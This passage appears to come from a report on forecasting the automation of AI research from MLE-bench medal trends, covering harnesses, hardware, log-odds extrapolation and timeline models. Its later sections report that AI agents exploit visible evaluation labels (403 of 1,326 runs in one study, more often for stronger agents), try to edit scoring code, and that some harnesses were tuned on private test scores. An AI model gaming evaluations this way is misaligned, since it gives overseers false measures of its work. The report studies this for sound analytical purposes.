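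Next, the researchers linked many such sessions over 24 hours under four search rules: extend the latest solution, extend the best one, balance strong solutions against less explored ones, or start afresh every time. No rule was significantly better than another. The largest gap between rules was 2.7 percentile points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 6.6.

Removing the outer search worked better than any of the rules. Malena, which leaves one session in control for the full 24 hours, won medals in 59.4% of attempts. That was 6.6 to 11.9 percentage points more than the four search rules, and all four differences were statistically significant. Malena was also better at choosing what to submit. On average, its chosen submission was 1.9 percentile points below its best candidate, compared with 6.8 for the rule of starting afresh. This is probably because one session scores all its candidates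 on the same validation data, while separate sessions each choose their own.

Extra agents did not help either. On 14 contests of intermediate difficulty, Malena won medals in 55.7% of attempts. The rate was 45.2% when the model was encouraged to delegate work to other agents, and 52.4% when three copies ran in parallel. When the three copies could also message one another, the rate fell to 33.3%, the only statistically significant change.

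Finally, the researchers compared Malena with four published harnesses on 30 contests, again with 24 hours and one A100. Besides MLEvolve and ScienceFlow, they tested Arbor, which maintains a tree of research ideas and assigns experiments to separate agents, and AiScientist, which directs specialised tools and subagents from a single conversation. The medal rates were as follows, with a dash for combinations they did not report:

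| Model | Malena | Arbor | AiScientist | MLEvolve | ScienceFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 62.5% | 45.8% | 47.1% | 39.2% | 24.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 52.2% | 50.0% | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 44.4% | 50.0% | 45.6% | 26.7% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.8% | – | 20.0% | 22.2% | – |

No elaborate harness beat the plain session with GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3. Arbor's lead with DeepSeek V4 Flash was within the margin of error. MLEvolve raised the mean percentile of Gemma 4, the weakest model, from 32.4 to 42.9, but the difference in medals was not significant.

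In the recorded runs, strong models organised the search themselves. In a contest on identifying individual whales, GLM 5.2 settled on a two-stage design within its first 17 recorded versions. It used the other 63 to improve parts of that design, for example by trying different image networks and adjusting the threshold for classifying a whale as new.

Brilliantov and colleagues built Malena themselves, so they may have tuned it better than the other harnesses, although they fixed bugs in those and tried alternative settings. They tested only models they could run on their own servers, which excludes Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini. Their error margins account for variation between runs but not for the choice of contests. Malena's medal rate also fell from 59.4% to 48.9% when it sent the model scheduled reminders of the time elapsed, so a ten-point difference between two "plain" sessions could come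 from details of the harness like this one.

### Evidence that harnesses still matter

Chen and colleagues found a much larger benefit from harness design. Their Pro² Agent investigates what is limiting performance, looks for published methods that might help and tests them one change at a time. On the low-tier contests, they compared it with a simple coding loop that used the same models and tools. Pro² Agent's first complete solution earned a medal in 57.6% of attempts, against 12.1% for the simple loop. After five solutions each, the rates were 66.7% and 30.3%.

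But comparing agents by number of solutions instead of hours favours an agent that prepares more thoroughly. Pro² Agent took about 11 minutes to build its first solution, and the simple loop took about two. The comparison shows that preparation improves early attempts, but not that the simple loop would still be far behind after 24 hours.

HMA is a stronger example because Li, Zhang and colleagues compared it with plain sessions that had the same six-hour limit. In HMA, two agents take turns working in a shared folder. Each runs at most five experiments before handing over to the other, which sees the files but not the earlier conversation. The last 15 minutes are for choosing a submission. Claude Opus 5 alone won medals in 72.4% of attempts. Alternating it with a fresh copy of itself gave 76.0%, and alternating it with GPT-5.6 Sol gave 78.2%.

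More than half of the gain therefore came from starting afresh, though the 76.0% figure comes from a single run per contest. In the high tier, adding a fresh copy of Claude Opus 5 did not change the medal rate, while adding GPT-5.6 Sol raised it from 46.7% to 62.2%. So harnesses can still matter on hard problems, even if their overall effect is now small compared with the gaps between models.

Whether to count these gains depends on what is being forecast. Plain sessions are the better measure of what a model can do alone, but results with the best available harness are more relevant to what an AI company could automate, since the company could use that harness.

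### Hardware and running time

Hardware has varied about as much as the harnesses. According to Chen and colleagues, R&D-Agent's GPT-5 result used one V100, an Nvidia GPU from 2017, and ML-Master 2.0 used two RTX 4090s. The agent MARS reached 56.0% with one A100, and MARS+ reached 62.7% with the same model and two H100s. Praxist and Claude Code ran on a pool of H100s, with up to eight experiments at once per contest.

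AIRA2's results show the effects of GPUs, time and model separately. These are its medal rates on 30 contests, each with a standard error of about five points:

| Set-up | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, 1 GPU | 22.2% | 41.1% | 51.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, 8 GPUs | 38.9% | 57.8% | 61.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 8 GPUs | 54.4% | 72.2% | 76.7% |

Increasing the running time from 3 to 24 hours added 18 or 19 points in every set-up. The next 48 hours added 10 points with one GPU but only 3 to 5 points with eight GPUs. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, AIRA2 did almost as well in 3 hours as it had in 24 with Gemini 3.0 Pro, so switching to the newer model helped almost as much as running the older one for eight times as long.

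The extra GPUs helped much less without a harness that shared results between them. In one test, Hambardzumyan and colleagues had eight workers start every solution from scratch instead of building on one another's programs. The workers' medal rate was 45.9% after 24 hours and 47.1% after 72 hours, both below the 51.1% that the normal version eventually reached with a single GPU.

Other agents also gain less as a run goes on. *ScienceFlow* (2026) reports medals in 35 of the 75 contests within four hours and in 54 by the end, counting the best of three runs. Pro² Agent won 53 medals in 24 hours and 57 in 48, with one run at each time limit.

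More hardware and time cannot explain most of the rise in medal rates since 2024. If they could, the trend would mostly measure spending, and it would flatten once teams stopped paying for more. Li, Zhang and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 on MLE-bench's standard GPU for a quarter of the standard time, and it won medals in 72.4% of attempts, compared with 17.1% for o1-preview with the AIDE agent. The main remaining explanations for the 55-point difference are the model and its coding environment, along with anything newer models learned about these contests in training.

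## Turning a medal trend into a forecast date

To turn a trend into a date, a forecaster chooses a scale, fits a line to past results and finds where it crosses a threshold. The obvious scale is the medal rate itself, the share of contests in which a system earns a medal. It rose from 17.1% in October 2024 (AIDE) to 61.3% in February 2026 (MLEvolve), or about 2.7 percentage points a month. A straight line at that pace reaches 80% in mid-September 2026 and 100% in April 2027, after which it gives impossible values above 100%.

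### Projecting in log-odds

Forecasters avoid impossible values by projecting the log-odds of a medal instead of the medal rate. If p is the medal rate as a fraction, the odds are p/(1 − p) and the log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)). A rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 99% has log-odds of 4.60. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so a straight line in log-odds never implies a rate above 100%. When converted back to percentages, the line becomes an S-shaped logistic curve, which is steepest at 50% and flattens towards both ends.

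There is also a practical reason to expect an S-shaped curve, though not necessarily a logistic one. Suppose an agent wins a medal whenever its ability exceeds a contest's difficulty, and most contests are of middling difficulty. As its ability rises steadily, the agent will win medals in a few easy contests, then in many middling ones, then in the few hard ones.

The calculation needs only two results and a threshold:

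| | Date | Medal rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE with o1-preview | 8 October 2024 | 17.1% | −1.58 |
| MLEvolve with Gemini 3 Pro | 14 February 2026 | 61.3% | 0.46 |
| Threshold | To be found | 80.0% | 1.39 |

The log-odds of a medal rose by 2.04 in 16.2 months, or about 0.126 a month. At that pace, the odds double every five and a half months. Reaching an 80% chance of a medal requires a further rise of 0.93, which takes another 7.4 months, until late September 2026.

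Praxist won 60 medals in August, a rate of exactly 80%, but Li and colleagues counted only its best attempts, and one medal fewer would have made the rate 78.7%. The best later result was HMA's 78.2% in October, when the trend line was at about 81%, so the forecast was accurate to within a few points.

This success is little help in choosing between the scales, because the straight line's forecast date for 80% was only two weeks earlier. The forecasts differ more at higher percentages. The straight line reaches 90% at the end of December 2026 and 99% in April 2027, while the log-odds line reaches 90% in April 2027 and 99% in November 2028.

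### How fragile the date is

OpenAI's table also contains a 77.8% result from 3 February 2026 by the agent Disarray, whose developers acknowledged using leaked test labels. If a forecaster ends the line at that result instead, the slope becomes 0.178 a month and the forecast date for 80% moves seven months earlier, to late February 2026. At that time, the best result without known leakage was still 61.3%.

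Even among undisputed entries, the choice affects the forecast date. According to the table Chan and colleagues maintain, another agent, PiEvolve, had already scored 61.3% on 5 January. Using that date moves the forecast to 30 July without changing either score. Random variation matters less. A change of one standard error (1.3 points) in MLEvolve's result moves the date by about three weeks either way.

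A line through two points always fits them perfectly, so the fit gives no estimate of its error. A better check is to fit all twelve successive records without known leakage, from October 2024 to January 2026. A least-squares line through their log-odds reaches 80% on 24 September, almost the same date as before. But the latest records lie well above that line, because progress sped up in late 2025. A line through only the September 2025 record of 36.4% and MLEvolve's result reaches 80% in early July.

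Another problem is that records depend on how many teams try. After the first batch in October 2024, the table gained seven entries by the end of September 2025, and then thirteen in the next five months. More entries mean more chances of a lucky or unusually well-equipped run, and a record can never go down. Some of the acceleration may therefore come from greater interest in the benchmark.

The calculation also assumes that a score of 100% is possible. Chan and colleagues list several faults in the contests. In one on speech recognition, the test set has too wide a range of labels, and in one on chemistry, test molecules are missing from a data file. Faults like these could prevent a good model from winning a medal, while others make a contest too easy. If the true ceiling is c, the forecaster should use ln(p/(c − p)). With the same two results, the forecast date for reaching 80% is early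 December 2026 if the ceiling is 90%, and March 2027 if it is 85%. OpenAI has postponed repairs until a planned second version of the benchmark to keep existing scores comparable. A trend that covers both versions will need an adjustment where the second begins.

### How forecasters did

Traders on Manifold, a website where people bet play money, could bet on *What year will the first AI exceed 80% on MLE-bench?* In July 2025, they put the probability at 34% for 2025, 33% for 2026 and 13% for 2027. The favourite, 2025, was wrong, since the best result without known leakage at the end of that year was 59.6%.

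A trader with the public table could have made a much closer forecast than 2025. A log-odds line through the October 2024 result and the May 2025 record of 31.6% reaches 80% in late December 2026, four months after Praxist's result.

The market is weak evidence about forecasters' skill, though. Its probabilities added up to 106%, including 4% for 2024, which was already over. By October the probabilities had not moved, and total trading had grown only from 6,881 to 7,012 units of play money. The question was also loosely worded. The title refers to when an AI will "exceed" 80%, but Manifold's rule below it requires at least 80%, without explicit training on the test set. Praxist's 60 medals, which are exactly 80%, would satisfy the rule but not the title. The rule also does not specify how many attempts an agent may make.

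Forecasts of other benchmarks mostly erred in the opposite direction, underestimating progress. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own. Superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting geopolitical events, and the general public were among those who underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

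Todd forecast in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. Scores reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, Todd expected 23% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% by the end of 2025. Todd blames the low forecasts on assuming a pace halfway between the faster trend since 2024 and the slower one before it, and on reading low scores on a linear scale, where a rise from 2% to 4% looks trivial. On a log scale, that rise is as large as one from 10% to 20%.

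Using log-odds would have helped with the second mistake but not the first. FrontierMath scores rose from 40% to 94%, or about 0.35 a month in log-odds. That is nearly three times the pace of the medal rate, so a forecaster cannot simply apply one benchmark's slope to another.

Forecasters can also expect progress too soon. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for SWE-bench Verified, which tests AI on real software bugs, was 88% for the end of 2025, but the final score was 81%. The best score had been 72% when they made their forecasts, so in log-odds they expected about twice as much progress as occurred. A logistic curve is already past its steepest point at 72%, though some argued that benchmarks saturate quickly once they reach the steep part of the S-curve.

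### From a benchmark date to a research date

Even a perfect forecast of the medal rate would give only the date when systems reach a given rate, not the date when they automate machine learning research. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), written with FutureSearch for the AI 2027 scenario, is the best-known attempt to get from a benchmark to the automation of work inside AI companies. It forecasts the arrival of a superhuman coder, a system with which a company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, each doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The definition covers carrying out experiments but not choosing them, so a system could meet it without being able to direct a research programme.

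The method begins with RE-Bench, a set of machine learning engineering tasks that human experts have also been scored on. Lifland and Jurkovic defined saturation as an average score of 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human could achieve in eight hours. They fitted a logistic curve to the record scores, with a ceiling of about 2.0, and the curve reached 1.5 in 2026. Moving the ceiling by 0.25 moved the date by about half a year. Thirteen forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected a score of 1.5 a little later. Their median date in August 2025 was 31 March 2027, according to Metaculus' *When will an AI achieve an score of 1.5 or higher* (2025).

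The forecasters then listed what an AI that saturates RE-Bench might still be unable to do, and estimated how long each gap would take to close. These are their median estimates, in months of progress at the 2024 pace:

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Much larger codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague goals, with no tests supplied | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
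| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

Lifland and Jurkovic then convert the gaps to calendar time, because AI may speed up the research that closes them. They assume that half of AI progress in 2024 came from better algorithms and half from more computing power. If algorithmic progress ran three times as fast while computing power grew at its old pace, overall progress would be twice as fast, and a 40-month gap would take 20 months to close. Their simulation raises the speed of progress gradually as the gaps close. It also subtracts up to about six months because companies have stronger models internally than they have released.

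In April 2025, this procedure gave median dates of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. Lifland's 80% interval ran from 2025 to beyond 2050.

An invented example shows why the gaps matter more than the benchmark. Two forecasters agree that a benchmark will saturate in June 2026:

| Invented gap, in months | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 6 | 12 |
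| Larger codebases | 3 | 9 |
| No automatic feedback | 4 | 16 |
| Cost and speed | 5 | 11 |
| Total | 18 | 48 |
| Date of automation | December 2027 | June 2030 |

Their dates are two and a half years apart, although they agree about the benchmark. Better benchmark data would not reduce their uncertainty much either. Suppose the saturation date has a standard deviation of 3 months and each of the four gaps has one of 6 months, all independent. The total has a standard deviation of √(3² + 4 × 6²), or 12.4 months. Knowing the exact saturation date would reduce that only to 12.0 months. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that the gaps were positively correlated, which makes the gaps' share of the uncertainty even larger.

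A forecast that started from MLE-bench would need similar gap terms. To reach automated research, it would need another for choosing research questions.

### Objections to the gap estimates

FutureSearch roughly agreed with the saturation date, but argued in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* that an AI that saturates RE-Bench might still be very far from a superhuman coder in real use. It disagreed most with Lifland and Jurkovic about feedback. RE-Bench lets an agent check its score at any time, and agents did so about ten times as often as human experts. At an AI company, a project's goals may be vague and may change along the way.

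Lifland took this concern seriously, writing that progress on easily scored tasks had repeatedly been a surprise while the effect on real work had been smaller than expected. The counterargument is that an AI able to complete month-long projects must have handled many vague subtasks, so much of the gap should have closed by then. The resulting estimate is still very rough. Lifland guessed ranges for three quantities, had the o3-mini model combine them, and accepted its answer of 0.8 to 45 months because it seemed about right.

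*Comments on AI 2027* contains the broader objection that forecasts of this kind have a poor record because people are bad at guessing which abilities a job requires. Once AI closes the known gaps, new ones appear. A reply in the same discussion partly concedes this, noting that people once thought chess would require general intelligence, but argues that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from superhuman coding than RE-Bench is. The distinction is fair, but it gives no way to estimate gaps that nobody has noticed. The forecast's allowance for anything overlooked ranges from 3 to almost 15 months, and no data constrain it.

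The dates were also sensitive to the rest of the model. In May 2025, Lifland revised it after outside criticism, and the median for a superhuman coder moved from December 2028 to March 2030. None of the listed changes concerned a RE-Bench score. The largest was a better treatment of diminishing returns to research, which shifted the median by about eight months.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, later replaced the method. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the earlier model had, largely because it predicted smaller speed-ups along the way. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the estimates earlier, with Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder shifting from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using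 AI for coding.

These revisions do not mean the AI 2027 scenario was far off. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised this estimate to about 75%. But the scenario depicted only one possible future, and its accuracy on such measures does not confirm the sizes of the gaps.

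### From benchmarks to measured speed-ups

The group's model had relied on time horizons, which measure an AI's ability by the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete with a given success rate. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. By August 2026, they wanted a measure closer to the work itself and preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at AI companies.

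The simplest version has three inputs, which Kokotajlo estimated as a current uplift of 2, a target of 20, and a doubling time of five months for the uplift minus 1. The uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. At five months per doubling, that is about 21 months, which gives a forecast of May 2028 for the automated coder.

The target is easier to interpret than a medal rate, but the starting value is hard to measure. A study by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was biased downward. In an internal survey, Anthropic's staff estimated about 4. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 delays the forecast arrival of the automated coder by about a year.

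In November, the group sharply changed its forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), relying above all on METR's investigation of Anthropic. METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). It measured progress with an index that combines the scores of many tests. Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on this index before October 2025 and about 29 from then on, a ratio of 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

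METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, this implies that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% even in the group's most aggressive model.

All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Their main methods gave these dates:

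- A linear projection of research taste, meaning skill in choosing and interpreting experiments, gave July or September 2027.
- A projection of how much of Anthropic's research its models had automated gave late 2027.
- A projection of staff estimates of AI's effect on their productivity gave mid-2028.
- The group's full model gave a median of February 2027 when the authors kept only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026. Requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May as well gave later dates.

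This is better evidence about automation than a benchmark's saturation date, because it concerns the pace of progress inside a company that is using AI for research. It is still uncertain. With the same 80% share, METR's lowest ratio would imply an AI speed-up of 1.08 and its highest 2.5. METR found that growth in training compute could not explain the acceleration, but it removed the supporting evidence from the public report.

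The new forecast also relies on benchmarks. Most of the tests in METR's index have clear goals and checkable results, so a faster rise in the index might exaggerate progress on vaguer work. The research-taste projection depends less on the 80% guess because it assumes no further acceleration from automation. But the full model depends heavily on that guess, and the forecasters could not firmly explain why the model had failed to anticipate the speed-up. They also published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors.

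### Erdil's longer estimate

In a conversation published by Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. By "intelligence explosion" they meant a process that produces AI more capable than any human expert. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which is not directly comparable with the November forecast because full automation is a broader milestone than a superhuman AI researcher.

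Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about a software-only singularity. In this scenario, computing power and real-world data stay roughly fixed, but AI uses them more and more efficiently to build better AI, and this loop continues through many orders of magnitude of improvement. Erdil thinks the evidence is too thin to give this more than a 10–20% chance over the next three years. Kokotajlo expects AI research to be fully automated soon, with slightly better than even odds that this happens in 2027, and thinks progress would then probably accelerate a great deal.

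Erdil and Kokotajlo could therefore agree on when agents will win medals in 90% of contests and still disagree widely about what follows. In a 2025 interview with Patel, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu expected artificial general intelligence to take another three decades, but Erdil's view has since moved closer to Kokotajlo's.

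## Leaked answers, test-set feedback and remembered solutions

A medal is good evidence of skill only if the agent won it by building a better model. An agent can also win one by finding the correct answers in its files, using scores on the hidden test data to guide its work, or remembering a solution that a human team published. These are all forms of contamination, and their effect on a forecast depends on how they change over time. Contamination that helps every agent about equally raises the trend but changes its slope little, whereas contamination that helps newer agents more makes progress look faster than it is.

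### Correct answers in the test files

MLE-bench makes most of its test sets from data that Kaggle released with labels, so its preparation scripts have to remove the labels from the files that agents receive. OpenAI keeps a list of known issues, which includes four contests where agents can still find the answers:

| Contest | Tier | What gives the answers away |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising gestures | Medium | The script copied a labelled training archive to make the test set, so each sample's file lists its gestures |
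| Locating a smartphone | High | The script deleted the true positions but left the log of the reference receiver they came from |
| Finding structures in kidney images | Medium | The script copied the files that outline the structures |
| Predicting which requests for free pizza succeed | Low | One data field holds the username of the person who gave the pizza |

The details of the gesture, smartphone and kidney leaks come from Brilliantov and colleagues, who repaired those scripts for their own study.

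Agents do find such leaks. In September 2025, the developers of an agent called Operand noticed a perfect score in the gesture contest while reading its logs. The agent had found the gestures listed in the test files and used them. OpenAI's table has an Operand entry from October 2025, with a medal rate of 39.6% and no mark for known leakage. OpenAI adds that mark only when developers acknowledge using leaked labels, so an unmarked entry may still have used them.

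Four contests out of 75 can add at most 5.3 percentage points to the medal rate. The limit is 4.5 points in the low tier, 5.3 in the medium tier and 6.7 in the high tier. The real gain is smaller if the agent would have won some of those medals without the leaks. Brilliantov and colleagues' results suggest that it can be close to zero. GLM 5.2, running in their minimal harness Malena, won medals in 59.4% of attempts on 29 contests with the original files. Three of those contests had leaks, which could add up to 10 points. On 30 contests with repaired files, its medal rate was 62.5%. The comparison is rough because the sets differ by one contest and the repairs also restored missing data in a chemistry contest. But if GLM 5.2 had relied heavily on the leaks, its medal rate would probably have fallen.

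The four known leaks could still affect a forecast. Suppose they all inflated MLEvolve's 61.3% in February 2026 but not o1-preview's 17.1% in October 2024. The corrected February figure would be 56.0%, and the log-odds line through the two results would reach 80% around 20 December 2026 instead of late September. No published evidence shows that MLEvolve used the leaks, so this is a worst case.

Other faults make a contest easier or noisier without revealing answers. In the speech recognition contest, the same speakers can appear in the training and test data, so a model can benefit from learning individual voices. In three other contests, the top and median human scores are so close that a tiny improvement can move an agent past much of the field.

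OpenAI plans to archive the current leaderboard and replace it after repairing the tasks. Until then, it asks developers to keep the faulty contests in their overall scores. Brilliantov and colleagues reported on 1 October 2026 that the official scripts still contained the bugs the team had repaired. While the official repairs are pending, a public list shows where to find the answers.

Known leaks cannot explain the highest score in OpenAI's table, Disarray's 77.8%, or an average of 58.3 medals. Even if four of those medals came from leaks, Disarray won medals in at least 76.5% of the other 71 contests. MLEvolve won 46 medals in total, so it won medals in at most 64.8% of those 71. At least 11.7 points of Disarray's lead must therefore have another explanation, such as a better agent, unreported leaks or the use of test scores.

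Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Team Reclaimed the Top Spot* says Disarray had zero error in the smartphone contest, which fits the known leak, and received yes-or-no feedback from the private test set. This is weak evidence, since the article celebrates the success of Baidu's rival agent, and Disarray's developers have not published code that would settle the question.

### Entries guided by test scores

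Developers who enter MLE-bench run the grading program themselves, so nothing technical stops a harness from calling it during a run. Doing so would be like seeing a Kaggle contest's private leaderboard before the deadline.

Even if the only feedback is whether a program earned a medal, a harness can keep generating programs until one does, which gives it the perfect selection that pass@k assumes.

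Brilliantov and colleagues measured part of this effect by comparing the submission each harness chose with the one that had the best test score. These are the medal rates with GLM 5.2 on 30 contests:

| Harness | Harness's own choice | Best test score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malena | 62.5% | 65.0% | 2.5 |
| Arbor | 45.8% | 47.5% | 1.7 |
| AiScientist | 47.1% | 49.9% | 2.8 |
| MLEvolve | 39.2% | 50.0% | 10.8 |
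| ScienceFlow | 24.4% | 40.0% | 15.6 |

Test scores would most help harnesses that are bad at choosing among their own programs. The table covers only the final choice. A harness that used test scores throughout a run could gain more, because it would also spend its time improving the programs that scored best on the test.

MLE-bench's maintainers moved two entries, Disarray and LoongFlow (which had scored 62.7%), to a separate list because of test-set feedback. In 2026, a user of the benchmark's GitHub page responded with an audit of the code and papers behind every entry. According to the audit, LoongFlow had used test scores to decide which programs to extend and when to stop. The audit also said that Disarray's developers had reported using test-set feedback but published no code. The auditor mainly objected that other entries had used similar methods and stayed on the main list.

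The most serious case concerned Famou-Agent, Baidu's agent, which had three entries on the main list with medal rates of 43.6%, 59.6% and 64.4%. The auditor found code in its public repository that graded every candidate program on the private test set and ranked it by

fitness = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) + m,

where s is the test score, with its sign reversed if lower scores are better. The bonus m is 1 for a bronze medal, 2 for silver, 3 for gold and 0 for no medal. Because the first term always lies between 0 and 1, a program that would win a medal always ranks above one that would not. An agent that evolves its programs by this measure is searching directly for medals on the test set.

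Famou-Agent's developers said that their agent used feedback only from a separate validation set. The auditor found no code for scoring on a validation set anywhere in the repository's history, and reported that the developers emptied the repository on 15 March 2026, after others had raised concerns. This is strong reason to doubt the developers' statement, but it doesn't prove the statement false, because the code was an example for one contest, on detecting insults, and the developers could have used different code for their leaderboard runs.

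Leeroo's agent KAPSO, with a medal rate of 50.7%, is a milder and clearer case. Its developers disclosed that they stopped a run as soon as the official grader awarded any medal. This prevents the agent from replacing a medal-winning submission with a worse one, but the test scores do not guide its search the way they would under Famou-Agent's code.

The auditor found complete implementations for only 15 of the 28 entries on the main list. Eight others had partial material, and five had no code or technical report. The maintainers rewarded secrecy by treating entries that nobody could check as compliant while moving two whose developers had been open about their methods. The auditor proposed a single list with columns for hardware, outside knowledge and test-set feedback, which would at least let forecasters choose which entries to include.

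The disputed entries have little effect on the trend. Three of the twelve successive records from October 2024 to January 2026 belong to Famou-Agent or KAPSO. A least-squares line through the log-odds of the other nine reaches 80% around 11 October 2026, compared with 24 September for all twelve. The dates are close because undisputed agents reached similar medal rates within weeks. Including Disarray as the latest result has a much larger effect.

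*AgentGA* (Tan, Chin and Zhang, 2026) tested an agent on 16 Kaggle contests with tabular data. The harness selected programs by their average validation score over five fixed splits of the training data. The researchers submitted the chosen predictions to Kaggle only after every run had ended, which rules out test-set feedback. The agent ranked above 71.1% of teams on average. Grading on Kaggle's own test data also avoids MLE-bench's faulty scripts, but the model could still remember solutions to old contests.

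### Agents that exploit a visible score

The disputes over MLE-bench were mainly about what developers had built into a harness. An agent can also decide on its own to raise a score without improving its model.

In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents pressed for higher scores would exploit evaluation labels they could see. They used 34 tasks, mostly adapted from Kaggle contests. Each task had training data, a public evaluation set whose labels were in the agent's folder, and a private evaluation set that the agent could not see. After each round, a simulated user reported the public score and demanded a better one, for up to 30 rounds. The researchers ran 13 agents three times on each task and used GPT-5.4 to look for code that exploited the public labels.

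Agents exploited the labels in 403 of the 1,326 runs. This happened on every task and with all but one of the 13 agents. They usually copied the labels into their predictions or trained on them. In a contest on reading historical Japanese characters, Claude Opus 4.6 raised its public score to a perfect 1.00 by converting the labels into predictions, but its private score was 0.00. The total of 403 is probably too low, because GPT-5.4 missed more cases than it wrongly flagged when its judgments were compared with those of human annotators.

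Better agents exploited the labels more often. Chen, Lau and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.77 between agents' private scores over the first five rounds and how often they exploited the labels. Over all 30 rounds, the correlation was 0.72. There were only 13 agents from four model families, so part of the correlation could reflect differences in how companies train their models. GPT models exploited the labels in 61% of runs, compared with 27% for Claude models.

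These rates do not carry over directly to MLE-bench, because the simulated user applied heavy pressure and the default instructions did not forbid using the labels. In a smaller test of four agents on three tasks, all 12 runs exploited the labels under the default instructions. Describing the labels as part of a held-out test set reduced this to 75% of runs, and an explicit ban reduced it to 8.3% (one run). Agents also exploited the labels sooner under heavier pressure, after an average of four rounds with the default demands and about 20 with mild encouragement.

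Agents may also tamper with the scoring program. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) gave two small models a workspace with editable evaluation code, and the models tried to alter it in about half the runs. Scoring with a protected copy made the changes useless. MLE-bench grades a file of predictions, so an agent cannot raise its official score merely by editing a script that reports it.

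The link between agents' ability and their use of leaked labels is the important result for the medal trend. If stronger agents are better at noticing exposed labels and more willing to use them, a leak that added no medals in 2024 could add several in 2026 on the same benchmark. Screening for cheating, as Li, Murtadha and colleagues did in August 2026, reduces this risk.

### Memory and general knowledge

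A language model may have read winning teams' methods and code during training. Whether this makes its medals misleading depends on what it learned.

The clearest problem is that a model may remember the test answers. In early experiments, Chan and colleagues gave GPT-4's base model the first few rows of data from Kaggle's introductory *Titanic* contest, and it reproduced several more. A model could in principle have memorised MLE-bench's test labels too, in which case a high score would not be evidence that it can do research.

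General knowledge of methods is at the other extreme. A model may have learned pseudo-labelling, which means labelling unlabelled data with its own confident predictions and then training on the result. Human experts also learn such techniques from old contests and use them in new ones, so a forecaster should count this as a real research skill.

An agent may know what worked in a particular contest, such as which pretrained network won or which quirk of the data mattered. It can then skip the experiments that a human team needed to find this out. A medal won that way overstates how well the agent would do on a problem that nobody had solved. New and live contests are a cleaner measure because they test whether the knowledge still helps when the problem changes.

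Harnesses can also supply such knowledge. According to the 2026 audit, some agents searched the web during a run for strong models and winning solutions, although MLE-bench's rules forbid agents from viewing solutions online. Others, including MLEvolve and ML-Master 2.0, came with a prepared store of advice that included models suited to the benchmark's tasks. The auditor listed 15 of the 28 main entries as using some form of outside knowledge. None of the six entries from October 2024 did. Measuring the rise since then therefore partly means comparing agents that had no outside help with agents that did.

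### Tests for remembered solutions

Chan and colleagues looked for signs of memory in 2024. They measured how familiar GPT-4o's base model was with each contest, using its main page and its five most popular discussion posts, which were typically by winners. For a document of n tokens (words or parts of words), familiarity was

F = (1/n) Σ p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁),

the average probability that the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it. Models tend to give higher probabilities to text they saw in training. The researchers found no correlation between familiarity and GPT-4o's performance.

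This is mildly reassuring, but a comparison between contests can hide the benefit of remembered solutions. A popular contest may have both more online discussion and stronger competitors, so the greater difficulty could cancel out that benefit.

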